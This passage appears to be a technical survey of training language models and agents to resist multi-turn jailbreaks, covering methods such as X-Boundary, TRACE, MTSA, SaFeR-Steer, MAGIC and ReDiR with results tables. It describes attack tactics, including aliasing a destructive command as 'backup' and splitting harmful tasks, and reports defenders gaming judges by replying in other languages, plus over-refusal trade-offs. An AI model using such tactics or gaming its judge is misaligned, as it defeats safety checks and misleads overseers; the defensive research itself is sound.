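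Adding the boundary-safe examples without the separation loss lowered over-refusal on Mistral-7B but raised RED QUEEN's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%. Adding the separation loss brought that rate back down to 13.5% and lowered over-refusal further. Lu and colleagues also found that using more boundary-safe examples reduced over-refusal but let more attacks through.

X-Boundary gave weaker protection to models trained to reason at length before answering. On a version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it reduced the success rate of ActorAttack from 83.5% to 34.0% and the success rate of RED QUEEN, an unseen attack, from 58.5% to 27.0%.

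### Labelling every turn

The August paper *TRACE* addresses over-refusal by labelling attack conversations turn by turn. It collects 4,000 conversations using five kinds of attack, then makes a separate training example from each conversation up to each user message. Another model labels whether the right action at that point is to answer, answer cautiously or decline. This trains the model to help during the harmless opening of an attack and refuse only in later turns.

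They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones in which up to three turns lead to a sensitive question. These 600 resemble the honest nephew's dialogue, but unlike it, they do not share their opening turns with an attack.

Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation, scores an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation, and chooses an action. SFT teaches this format. A variant of GRPO then rewards accurate risk scores and suitable replies. When the correct action is to answer, the reward penalizes a flat refusal as heavily as a harmful reply, so the model cannot earn a high reward by refusing everything.

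On average, 14.5% of attacks succeeded against the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model complied with 93.3% of prompts in over-refusal tests. The test set used different harmful goals from the training set. The average covers five attack types from training and two new ones, FITD and AMA, so it mostly reflects familiar attacks. The model had the lowest attack success rate of any defence on six of the seven types, including at least one of the new ones.

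The developers replaced a reply with a refusal only where the label was "decline". Where the label was "answer cautiously", they kept the attacked model's reply, so SFT may teach some of the half-compliant answers that the reward later has to discourage.

### Training on single-turn pairs alone

A separate method also named *TRACE* (trajectory return attribution and contrastive erasure, October 2026) trains on single requests instead of conversations. Each of its 400 training examples contains one harmful request, a safe reply and a harmful reply. "Trajectory" here means the sequence of words within a reply, and the method's main idea is to decide which of those words should get the most training.

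For the safe reply, it compares the original model with a public copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed from the weights. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $c_j$ is everything before it, the contrast between the two models is

$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid c_j) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j \mid c_j),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\pi_{\text{abl}}$ the altered copy. A high value marks a token that belongs to refusing. The method then adds the contrasts of later tokens at a discount:

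$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}.$$

Suppose a reply begins "I cannot help", with contrasts of 0.6 for "I", 1.0 for "cannot" and 0 for everything after. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "cannot" scores 1.0 and "I" scores $0.6 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 1.1$. "I" scores higher despite its smaller contrast because its score includes half the score of "cannot". The method rescales these scores into weights $w_j$ and minimises $-\sum_j w_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid c_j)$.

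For the harmful reply, the method picks up to ten positions where training has most raised, or least lowered, the probability of the harmful token relative to the original model. At each one it trains against a mixture of that token and the model's own most likely alternatives, so that the model cannot simply switch to a near-synonym. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}} \lVert \nabla_\theta (\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}) \rVert_2.$$

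The last term penalises large gradients to limit how far each update moves the model. It replaces ordinary instruction data, so this method has no mixing ratio.

Theorem 3.3 gives conditions under which such training would limit risk in a conversation. Let $Q(c)$ be the total probability that a model gives to unsafe next tokens at a point $c$. The theorem matches points in an attack with points in the training replies that share the same harmful intent. It assumes that training cut the unsafe probability at each matched training point by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. It also assumes that the move between a single request and a conversation changes unsafe probability by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, once for the trained model and once for the original. At a matched point in the attack, these give

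$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\, Q_{\text{old}}(c).$$

Summing over the conversation bounds the expected number of unsafe replies, $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{R} \le \big[1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\big] B + L.$$

Here $B$ is the unsafe probability the original model would have along the conversations the trained model reaches, $\rho$ is the share of $B$ at matched points, and $L$ is any increase in unsafe probability at unmatched points. The bound also requires every unsafe reply to include at least one token counted as unsafe. With $L = 0$, the bound falls below $B$ only if some points match and $\Delta > 2\varepsilon$.

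If training cuts the unsafe probability by a factor of ten, the conversation changes that probability by at most a factor of two, and 60% of $B$ lies at matched points, the bound is $0.64B$. If the conversation can change the probability by a factor of four, the bound rises to $1.36B$ and no longer guarantees an improvement.

The developers did not estimate $\rho$, $\varepsilon$ or $L$ for any model. They note that $B$ is not the original model's own risk, because the two models may steer a conversation differently. The theorem therefore gives only the conditions that transfer would require, and experiments are needed to show whether transfer happened.

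None of the seven attack types in the experiments appeared in training. The Llama-3.1-8B figures below compare the method with DPO and X-Boundary trained on the same 400 examples.

| Attack success (%) | Untrained | DPO | X-Boundary | October TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 58.2 | 54.8 | 57.3 | 22.1 |
| Crescendo | 56.0 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 31.3 |
| Human jailbreaks from 2024, replayed | 68.0 | 62.0 | 65.5 | 22.8 |
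| SafeDialBench, replayed | 43.4 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 17.6 |
| STAR | 61.3 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 43.3 |
| RACE | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.3 | 18.9 |
| X-Teaming | 91.8 | 92.5 | 88.8 | 34.0 |
| Average | 59.9 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 27.1 |

Over-refusal explains only part of the improvement. With its default settings, the trained model refused 17.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 5.5%. With a weaker gradient penalty, it refused 12.2%, about the same as the X-Boundary model's 12.8%, and its average attack success rate was 31.3%, compared with 60.9% for X-Boundary. The strongest penalty lowered attack success to 23.6% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 47.5%. The developers measured over-refusal on this one model only.

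They also chose the settings on Llama-3.1-8B using the same attacks used in the reported results, and the method is sensitive to those settings. Average attack success was 27.1% at $\lambda = 0.5$ but 43.6% at $\lambda = 0$ and 40.3% at $\lambda = 0.9$. Similar settings gave averages of 26.6% on Gemma-3-1B and 27.3% on Qwen-3.5-9B, so tuning to one model does not explain the whole effect. However, X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B.

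The averages across all five models are less trustworthy. *TRACE* reports the lowest attack success in all 35 combinations of model and attack, but some of its scores look like copying errors. The scores for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B on all seven attacks, and one baseline's scores on Qwen-3.6-27B match its Llama scores on six of the seven. Different models are unlikely to produce the same figures to two decimal places.

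### Whether multi-turn data are necessary

Multi-turn data do not seem necessary for a large improvement. The October results suggest this, as does a comparison by Lu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with circuit breaking on single-turn harmful data, then repeated the training with data from SafeMTData added.

| Training data | ActorAttack success (%) | RED QUEEN success (%) | Crescendo success (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
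|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 8.2 |
| Single-turn | 63.0 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 12.4 |
| Single-turn and SafeMTData | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 31.0 |

Single-turn data accounted for most of the reduction in RED QUEEN's attack success rate and more than half of the reduction in Crescendo's. The added data made the largest difference on ActorAttack, the attack used to generate it, though it also cut the other two rates by at least half. These further reductions may not be evidence for training on conversations. According to the appendix, Lu and colleagues paired the harmful replies collected with SafeMTData's multi-turn attacks with the corresponding single-turn requests. The benefit may have come from a wider range of harmful answers rather than from the preceding turns.

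Multi-turn data may still give better protection. X-Boundary with its original data reduced ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B by 72%, while the October method reduced it on Llama-3.1-8B by 62%. For Crescendo, the reductions were 71% and 44%. This is weak evidence because the models, attackers and judges differed. The October experiments do not settle the question either, because every baseline in them trained on the same 400 single-turn examples. X-Boundary's poor results there are therefore limited evidence of how it performs with the data it was designed for.

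Multi-turn data is more clearly needed for harmless conversations than for attacks. A single-turn pair can teach a model to refuse a fraud script, but it can't show the model four sensitive questions followed by a legitimate fifth. Developers who start from single-turn pairs save effort on attack dialogues, and would benefit from putting that effort into harmless conversations of this kind for both training and testing.

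## Reinforcement learning against an attacker that adapts during the conversation

Training on recorded conversations changes how a model replies, so the recordings stop matching its behaviour. Suppose the training set includes the dishonest nephew's conversation. At turn 4 the chatbot lists what a caller needs, and at turn 5 the nephew thanks it for the list and asks for a script. After training, the model instead explains at turn 4 how the aunt can make the call herself. The recorded fifth message no longer fits, because in it the nephew thanks the model for a list the model never gave. A real attacker would respond to the new reply, perhaps by saying that his aunt can't speak on the phone, but the recording has no such message.

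The model therefore trains on conversations it would no longer have, and not on the attacks that its new behaviour would prompt. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this gap between training and use covariate shift, and attributes it to the common practice of training only on the last turn. Live rollouts, which are conversations the current model generates during training, can close the gap because the attacker responds to the model's actual replies.

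An attacker that reads the replies also seems to do better on goals from a collection it wasn't trained on. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared such an attacker with SEMA, which writes all its messages before the conversation starts. Both used Qwen2.5-14B and were trained on goals from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. On other AdvBench goals, SEMA did better against three of four target models. On HarmBench, another collection, the attacker that reads replies succeeded 82% to 89% of the time against three models absent from its training, compared with 72% to 80% for SEMA. The two attackers also had different rewards, so reading the replies may not explain the whole gap.

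### The training loop

The methods differ in detail, but a full loop runs as follows:

1. The trainer gives an attacker model a harmful goal, and the attacker writes an opening message.
2. The model in training replies. The attacker reads the reply and writes its next message, and the two continue until they reach a turn limit or the attack succeeds.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores each reply for safety and usefulness.
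4. The trainer combines the scores into one reward for the conversation.
5. The trainer repeats this several times from the same starting point. GRPO or a similar method then makes the replies from the better conversations more likely.
6. In co-training, the trainer also updates the attacker, which earns reward when the model gives a harmful reply.

Harmless requests go into the same training, with a reward for helpful answers, to discourage blanket refusal.

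Some methods skip step 4. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each of the attacker's messages separately, so a message that draws out a partly harmful reply earns reward even if the attack later fails. Separate scores suit an attacker because it can try again. How scores are combined matters more for the model under attack, because one harmful reply may be enough to cause the damage.

### Combining the scores

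Suppose four replies score 1, 1, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.75 and their minimum is 0. If the reward is the mean, the good replies partly make up for the bad one, and a single lapse lowers the reward less in a longer conversation, by 0.25 over four turns but only 0.1 over ten. The model therefore learns to behave well on the whole. If the reward is the minimum, it learns to avoid any bad turn, because good replies elsewhere can't raise the reward. A conversation that scores 0.7 at every turn gets a lower reward than the first under the mean but a higher one under the minimum.

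The minimum has a weakness early in training, because it gives a conversation 0 whether it contains one harmful reply or four. If every conversation in a GRPO group contains a harmful reply, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The mean would still give the highest score to the conversation with the fewest harmful replies.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, combine the two in a rule they call the Trajectory-Consistent Summative Reward, or TCSR. For turn scores $r_1, \ldots, r_T$ it is

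$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t ,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the conversation with one lapse gets 0.375, the steady one 0.7 and one with four zeros 0. The rule thus prefers the steady conversation, as the minimum does, but still rewards the model for cutting four lapses to one.

Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty produces a more negative advantage. Suppose four conversations in a group of five score 1 on every turn, and the fifth scores 1, 1, 0 and 1. The fifth conversation's advantage is −0.2 if the reward is the mean score, −0.5 if it is TCSR at $\lambda = 0.5$, and −0.8 if it is the minimum score. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the advantage −2 in all three cases.

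Each turn's score is a weighted sum, from 0 to 1, of the judge's ratings for safety, usefulness and faithfulness. With equal weights, a harmful reply that was fully useful and faithful would score 0.67, the same as a safe and faithful reply that was useless. Taking the minimum turn score therefore protects against harmful turns only if safety has enough weight.

### SaFeR-Steer's three stages

SaFeR-Steer trains models that take images as well as text. In one test conversation, the user sends a picture of a hooded figure in front of computer code, asks what it shows, and then asks how such a person would break into a database and avoid detection.

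Stage one turns single questions about images into scripts of up to ten user messages. Some scripts are harmless, some hide a risky aim, and some are strong attacks. Hu and colleagues keep the strong attacks only if they work against a fixed model. In stage two, one model rewrites the user's messages as the conversation develops, and a stronger model answers. They keep a conversation only if every reply meets a safety threshold and the average reply meets a helpfulness threshold. The model in training then learns to imitate the answers in the 12,934 remaining dialogues through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

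Stage three trains the model in live conversations with a "Safety Tutor", a prompted language model that scores each reply and writes the next attack in response. The model being trained has five conversations from each of 2,000 starting points, and GRPO updates it using the combined reward. The tutor adapts its attacks within a conversation but does not learn from one conversation to the next.

The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on multi-turn tests that Hu and colleagues built. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, graded each conversation as pass or fail.

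| Training | Safety passes (%) | Helpfulness passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 27.1 |
| SaFeR-VLM, trained on single questions | 32.4 | 46.7 |
| Stage-two SFT only | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without stage two | 24.5 | 42.4 |
| All stages, without the tutor's adaptive attacks | 51.1 | 64.0 |
| All stages, without TCSR | 51.1 | 65.9 |
| All stages | 55.5 | 70.2 |

Good demonstrations account for most of the gain. Reinforcement learning without them scored well below SFT alone, and the tutor's adaptive attacks added only about four points of safety and six of helpfulness. That comparison probably understates the value of live rollouts, because the model can still write its own replies to scripted user messages. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the full method passed 64.9% on safety. SaFeR-VLM, a single-turn method, reached 55.2%, ahead of SFT on multi-turn dialogues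 at 50.3%.

The safety score also measures style. The judge rates safety from −3 to 3, and a conversation needs an average of at least 2.8 to pass. A correct refusal that lectures the user gets 2 and a bare "no" gets 1 or less, so an untrained model can fail without doing harm. A separate analysis removes most of this problem by counting a reply as a failure only if its score is negative, which means the judge considers it harmful. By this measure, an estimated 9% of conversations with the untrained model would get through ten turns without a failure, compared with 80% after training, so training changed much more than the model's tone.

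On SafeMT, a benchmark from another group, the protection weakened as conversations got longer. Training the 3B model cut attack success in two-turn conversations by about three quarters, from 25.6% to 6.2%. In eight-turn conversations it cut the rate by just over a third, from 33.5% to 20.8%, even though three quarters of the stage-three dialogues had at least seven turns.

### Scoring a reply by where it leads

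A turn score cannot show that a harmless-looking reply sets up a harmful one later. MTSA handles this by playing the conversation to its end. At turn $h$, with history $s_h$, it takes two possible replies, $r$ and $r'$, lets the conversation continue from each and scores the two endings. It then trains the model to minimise

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r' \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r' \mid s_h)}\right] - \big[R - R'\big]\right)^2 ,$$

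where $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two endings and $\eta$ sets how far the model may move. The first bracket measures how much training has shifted the model towards $r$, and the loss is smallest when that shift is proportional to the difference between the endings.

In the bank example, $r$ could explain how the aunt can make the call, and $r'$ could list what a caller needs. Neither is clearly harmful at turn 4. If the first leads to an ending that scores 0.9 and the second to a script that scores 0.2, the difference is 0.7. At $\eta = 1$, the loss is smallest when the odds of the first reply over the second have roughly doubled, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2.0$. If the scores differed by only 0.1, the odds would need to rise by about 11%. DPO would treat both cases the same, because the first reply is preferred in each.

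The approach comes from multi-turn preference learning. Researchers usually estimate future reward by training a second model, called a critic, to predict it, but Guo and colleagues say that these predictions are often poor over several turns. They follow a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, which uses the score of a sampled ending instead. This adds noise, because the same reply can lead to a good ending once and a bad one the next time. MTSA builds its pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring continuations, which gives a clear contrast but may also select continuations that scored high or low by chance.

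MTSA trains for three rounds. In each round, an attacker based on Zephyr-7B holds conversations of up to five turns with the target model on 600 harmful goals, and the target also answers 1,000 harmless prompts. Both models are then updated. The attacker writes a plan before each message and learns by DPO, with a reward for both harmful replies and variety. The current models generate the conversations at the start of each round, but the models change during the update while the conversations stay the same, so MTSA's training data matches the current models less closely than SaFeR-Steer's does.

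Guo and colleagues compared it with MART and HARM, two earlier methods that also use automated red-teaming. The table gives results with Zephyr-7B as the target after three rounds. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench measure general usefulness.

| Training | Success of the final MTSA attacker (%) | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 78.4 | 6.76 |
| HARM | 52.5 | 73.9 | 6.35 |
| MART | 48.5 | 74.8 | 6.46 |
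| MTSA | 23.5 | 77.5 | 6.78 |

The comparison favours MTSA because the test uses its own attacker. But the training also helped against two attacks from elsewhere, cutting ActorAttack's success rate from 43.5% to 12.5% and RED QUEEN's from 57.5% to 19.5%. Both attacks were new to the model, but their tactics were not entirely new, because Guo and colleagues built their attacker around tactics from existing multi-turn attacks. One of these tactics turns a harmful aim into its opposite, much as RED QUEEN's user claims to be preventing a crime.

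The evidence on over-refusal is inconsistent. The paper's results table shows false refusals on XSTest falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, but its discussion of a separate chart reports a 5.62% increase. Either change would be much smaller than the rise Lu and colleagues found after SFT. The whole procedure used about a fifth more tokens than training on the last turn alone.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

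*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) treats safety training as a game between two separate models, an attacker that rewrites requests and a defender that answers them. The defender tries several answers to one rewritten request and learns from them by GRPO while the attacker is frozen. When the defender is frozen, the attacker tries several rewrites and learns which ones work. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model for both roles, and Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing goals then pull the same parameters in different directions.

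If a safe fallback such as refusal is always available, a defender at the equilibrium of the attacker-defender game provably answers safely whatever the attacker sends. But at this equilibrium the defender must give the best possible response to every message, and training covers only the messages the attacker tries.

Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as multi-turn, but its training algorithm uses one message and one reply. In their multi-turn test, at least one of X-Teaming's ten strategies succeeded for 94.9% of harmful goals against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 85.4% after MAGIC and 89.9% after Self-RedTeam. The success rate of individual attempts fell from 50.7% to 43.0% after MAGIC. The gains were larger against unseen attacks that end in a single message. For example, the success rate of TAP, which searches over many rewrites of a request, fell from 63.8% to 35.6%. Training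 against an attacker that adapts only between training rounds therefore does not replace training against one that adapts within the conversation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained multi-turn attackers, but they too report only defenders co-trained on single messages. The best of these defenders, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, cut attack success on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. It answered 93.6% of harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 95.6%.

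### Narrow attackers and lenient judges

Under GRPO, the attacker uses a successful tactic more and more often, so other tactics get fewer chances to succeed and the attacker may end up using little else. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request. They tried two remedies that encourage varied wording. One slightly increased the diversity of attacks but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant tactic in place.

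A defender trained against a narrow attacker can remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack, just as if it had been trained on a dataset with one style of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender was much weaker on DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks, where attacks still succeeded 24.0% of the time. They suspect the narrow attacker is the cause, and suggest rewarding new strategies directly or adding jailbreaks from other sources. MTSA rewards its attacker for differences in meaning and wording, and starts its training with the 100 least similar of 400 example attacks, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written templates still limit the attacks it tries. MAGIC's attacker combined tactics, for instance by adding a role-play and then translating the request into French, but Wen and colleagues found that its range depended heavily on its initial training.

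A weak attacker causes a different problem, because the defender learns little when almost every attack fails. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started co-training with an untrained attacker, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely across three repeats.

The judge can fail too, because the defender learns to write replies that score well, whether or not they are safe. For example, it can answer in another language that the judge scores less reliably. Bullwinkel and colleagues block this by giving a reward of zero when the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin. They also give the attacker zero for prompts that contain headings, code blocks or numbered lists, which usually mean that the attacker has answered the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the defender to answer it.

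Such rules catch only the tricks someone has noticed. A more general check is to test with a judge that was not used in training, as MAGIC's results illustrate. MAGIC used Qwen3Guard both as the reward and for most of its safety tests. On unmodified HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of replies harmful before training and 1.9% after. In a separate test on what appear to be similar requests, GPT-4o rated 25.6% harmful before and 13.4% after. The gap between the judges after training would be expected if part of what the model learned was which replies Qwen3Guard accepts. SaFeR-Steer's tutor carries a related risk because it both attacks and scores. If it does not recognise some kind of harm, it is unlikely to try to elicit it or to penalise replies that contain it.

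### Refusing as the easy way to win

Refusal scores well against every attack, so another part of the reward has to discourage it. Half of MAGIC's training requests are harmless, and the defender is penalized for refusing them. The attacker rewrites these requests too. Its reward is roughly the defender's with the sign reversed, so it gains reward by making a harmless request look suspicious enough to refuse. The defender therefore trains on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Wen and colleagues removed parts of the method in experiments on Qwen2.5-7B to see what each contributed.

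| Training | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| No attacker, plain harmful requests | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Attacker without initial attack training | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The full method let through more WildJailbreak attacks than any of the reduced versions, so the adaptive attacker did not make the model more resistant here. It did help the model distinguish harmful from harmless requests and keep answering the harmless ones. Without an attacker, the model refused about half of the harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks but almost none of those in XSTest, so a single over-refusal test could have missed the problem.

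MAGIC's harmless requests are all single messages. SaFeR-Steer comes closer to training on long harmless conversations, because its first stage writes a harmless script and a risky one from the same question and image. But its live stage draws on conversations chosen for their risk. Its judge also does not mark a correct refusal as unhelpful, so a model could score high on helpfulness in its tests and still refuse too often. A fuller version of the training loop would sometimes give the simulated user an honest purpose, hide that purpose from the model, and penalise a refusal at any turn of those conversations.

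## Training on recorded agent runs with tool calls

Training examples for agents have to show the model what to do as well as what to say, because an agent can cause harm directly, for example by deleting a directory. A fraud script written by a chatbot causes harm only if someone uses it.

Whether an action is harmful also depends on the state of the files or accounts it touches. Deleting a folder is routine if its contents are backed up, but causes permanent data loss if the folder holds the only copy. In one attack pattern from MT-AgentRisk, the 2026 agent benchmark by Li and colleagues, the user first has the agent define "backup" as another name for a destructive command, and later asks it to run "backup". The second request is harmful only because the first one left that definition on the machine. An agent that found such a definition already in place could learn of it only from the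 results of its tool calls, so the training examples need to include those results.

Timing also matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that has given half of a set of harmful instructions can still withhold the rest, but an agent that apologises after deleting files has not prevented the harm. The training example must show the model stopping early enough to prevent it.

### Refusing at the first instruction

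Early agent training data covered the simplest case, where the user openly states the harmful task at the start. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) generated such data from abstract chains of actions. They used a language model to build chains of one to five actions that could serve a harmful purpose, drawing on 42 general capabilities such as searching the web or managing files. They kept 240 chains after a manual check.

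Each capability had several simulated tools, so one chain could produce many concrete tasks. For example, a chain of four capabilities with three tools each has 3⁴ = 81 versions. For each version, a language model wrote a harmful instruction that required those tools. It also wrote harmless instructions from the same chains, including borderline ones such as security testing. Because harmful and harmless tasks use the same sequences of tools, the model being trained can't tell them apart by the tools alone.

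One filter checked that each instruction was correctly labeled as harmful or harmless. Another had Mistral-Large, which almost never refused such tasks, try to carry out each instruction, which exposed instructions with missing details. Mistral-Large also produced the example runs for harmless tasks, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals for harmful ones. The full set had 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from two public tool-use datasets.

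Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on this data and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The table shows their results before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Harmless tasks refused (%) | Score on harmless tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
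| Functionary-Small | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 |

Two of the models got better at harmless tasks, probably because the example runs taught them to use tools. When Zhang and colleagues left the harmless examples out of Qwen's training, its score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%. Prompting the original Qwen to reason before each action raised the score to 69.3% without any training, so the model could improve for reasons unrelated to safety.

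The results show that a few thousand synthetic tasks could teach a 2025 model to refuse an openly harmful job, but not that the model would stop partway through one. In the data, the agent refuses only in response to an opening instruction, and it finishes the task in every example with several tool calls. Zhang and colleagues left cases where users add requests during the task to future work.

### Recording attacks that unfold over several turns

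The tasks in MT-AgentRisk use a file system, a terminal, a database, the note-taking service Notion and a browser on five websites, and each attack takes two to seven messages. About 70% of the attacks keep the harmful command whole but hide it, for example under a new name or in a file for the agent to run later. The rest split the task into parts that cause harm when combined.

Attack success rose by 27 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet when the request was spread over several turns, but by only 9 for DeepSeek-v3.2, which ended at 89% and had little room to rise. A judge model decided whether each attack succeeded, and it agreed with human reviewers 93.5% of the time. Some runs ended with the task neither completed nor refused. Li and colleagues attributed 74% of these to technical errors, so an agent can have a low attack success rate because it fails at the task, not only because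 it is cautious.

ReDiR, the method in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, trains on recordings of these attacks. Dai and colleagues used 55 of the 70 file-system tasks for training and held out the other 15. They ran the untrained agent through the attacks and saved the full history of each run just after the user's last message, before the agent responded. This gave 78 recorded states from 43 tasks. They discarded two in which the agent had already done the damage, leaving 76.

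To get a correct next action for each state, Dai and colleagues then combined the scattered parts of the request into a single plain statement of the task, keeping the same system instructions and tool list. In the example with two helper functions, the model would receive an open request to run the destructive command instead of a request to call two functions by name. Models are more likely to refuse when the goal is stated openly.

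The untrained model produced eight candidate responses to each of the 55 plain statements, 440 in all. A candidate passed the first check only if it ended the run with the agent software's "finish" action and called no other tool. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the response clearly declined the task and named a risk that applied to it. Dai and colleagues removed duplicates and kept at most three responses per task, which left 52 responses covering 28 tasks.

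That left 27 tasks with none, because all eight candidates either went along with the plain request or failed one of the checks. ReDiR therefore mainly teaches a model to recognise scattered versions of requests that it would already refuse in plain form. It cannot directly teach a refusal that the model never produces.

The last step paired each usable response with a scattered history from the same task. If the model already stopped correctly at that point, the pair was left out. If the model decided to refuse but didn't issue a valid "finish" action, training covered only the words of that action, to teach the model to actually stop when it refuses. Otherwise, training covered the whole response. The final set kept one response per state and had 20 harmless examples and 36 attack examples from 21 tasks.

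### Training a summary of the history

Ordinary fine-tuning on so few examples could easily damage the model's other skills. ReDiR keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on that summarises the history before each action. The add-on consists of low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights) and eight learned vectors.

Before the agent acts, the model processes the history $h_t$ with the adapters switched on and produces eight summary vectors, $Z_t$. The adapters are then switched off, and the original model chooses its action with the summary appended to the history:

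$$Z_t = g_\phi(h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, Z_t).$$

Training changes only $\phi$, the weights of the add-on. For one attack history $h$ with correct response $y$, and one harmless history $b$, the loss is

$$-\frac{\sum_j w_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h, Z, y_{<j})}{\sum_j w_j} \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid b, Z)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid b)\big).$$

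The first term makes the correct response more likely. The weights $w_j$ are four times as large for the first 16 tokens, and for those that choose the "finish" action, as for the rest. The second term penalises how far the summary shifts the model's output on a harmless task, with $\lambda = 3$.

In the file-system attack, the summary after the directory listing should have little effect, because the user has not yet asked for anything harmful. Once the user asks the agent to delete each directory in turn, the summary should make the model more likely to choose "finish" before it issues the first deletion. The extra processing raised the average time per action on Qwen3.5-9B from 10.2 to 12.7 seconds.

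Training worked best when the correct responses came from the model itself. In a test on 30 attacks, none succeeded after training on Qwen3.5-9B's own refusals, compared with 13.3% after training on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's refusals and 36.7% after training on Kimi-K2.5's. Dai and colleagues suggest that a frozen model can't easily reproduce another model's way of refusing.

### New tools and a new kind of attack

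Dai and colleagues compared ReDiR with two other defences. ToolShield, from the MT-AgentRisk paper, has the agent try out tools in a sandbox and write safety notes for itself. MAGE uses a second model, which records possible risks and checks each action before it runs. The first results column covers 295 tasks on eight tools and websites absent from the training data. The other two come from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark. Each cell lists results for Qwen3.5-9B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in that order.

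| Defence | MT-AgentRisk, new tools: attack success (%) | AgentDojo: attack success (%) | AgentDojo: usefulness on harmless tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 / 41.0 / 63.4 | 20.7 / 17.1 / 4.1 | 83.5 / 56.7 / 27.8 |
| ToolShield | 51.9 / 26.1 / 49.2 | 15.5 / 13.7 / 4.7 | 80.4 / 41.2 / 29.9 |
| MAGE | 25.4 / 15.9 / 33.6 | 1.2 / 1.1 / 0.5 | 69.1 / 48.5 / 20.6 |
| ReDiR | 6.1 / 0.0 / 6.8 | 13.1 / 11.8 / 3.5 | 88.7 / 54.5 / 26.7 |

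On new tools, ReDiR cut attack success by about 90% or more. The agents deliberately stopped before the harm in 86% to 98% of runs, so the drop was not due to their becoming less competent. The comparison disadvantages ToolShield, which is meant to explore each new tool but here had notes only from the file system.

Dai and colleagues had already used some of the new tools, however, when they chose ReDiR's settings on a sample of file-system, terminal and database tasks. The settings matter a great deal, and when the extra weight was on the first 8 tokens instead of 16, 43% of attacks on that sample succeeded. ReDiR's overall results are similar without the terminal and database tasks, though. On the other 155 tasks, attacks succeeded against Qwen 5.8% of the time with ReDiR and 67.7% without it.

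The published file-system figures are weaker evidence of transfer because they combine the 15 held-out tasks with the 55 used for training. Better evidence comes from a separate test that started the Qwen agent from recorded states like those used in training. The agent stopped safely 93.8% of the time on states it had trained on and 95.5% of the time on states from held-out tasks, so it had not merely memorised its examples.

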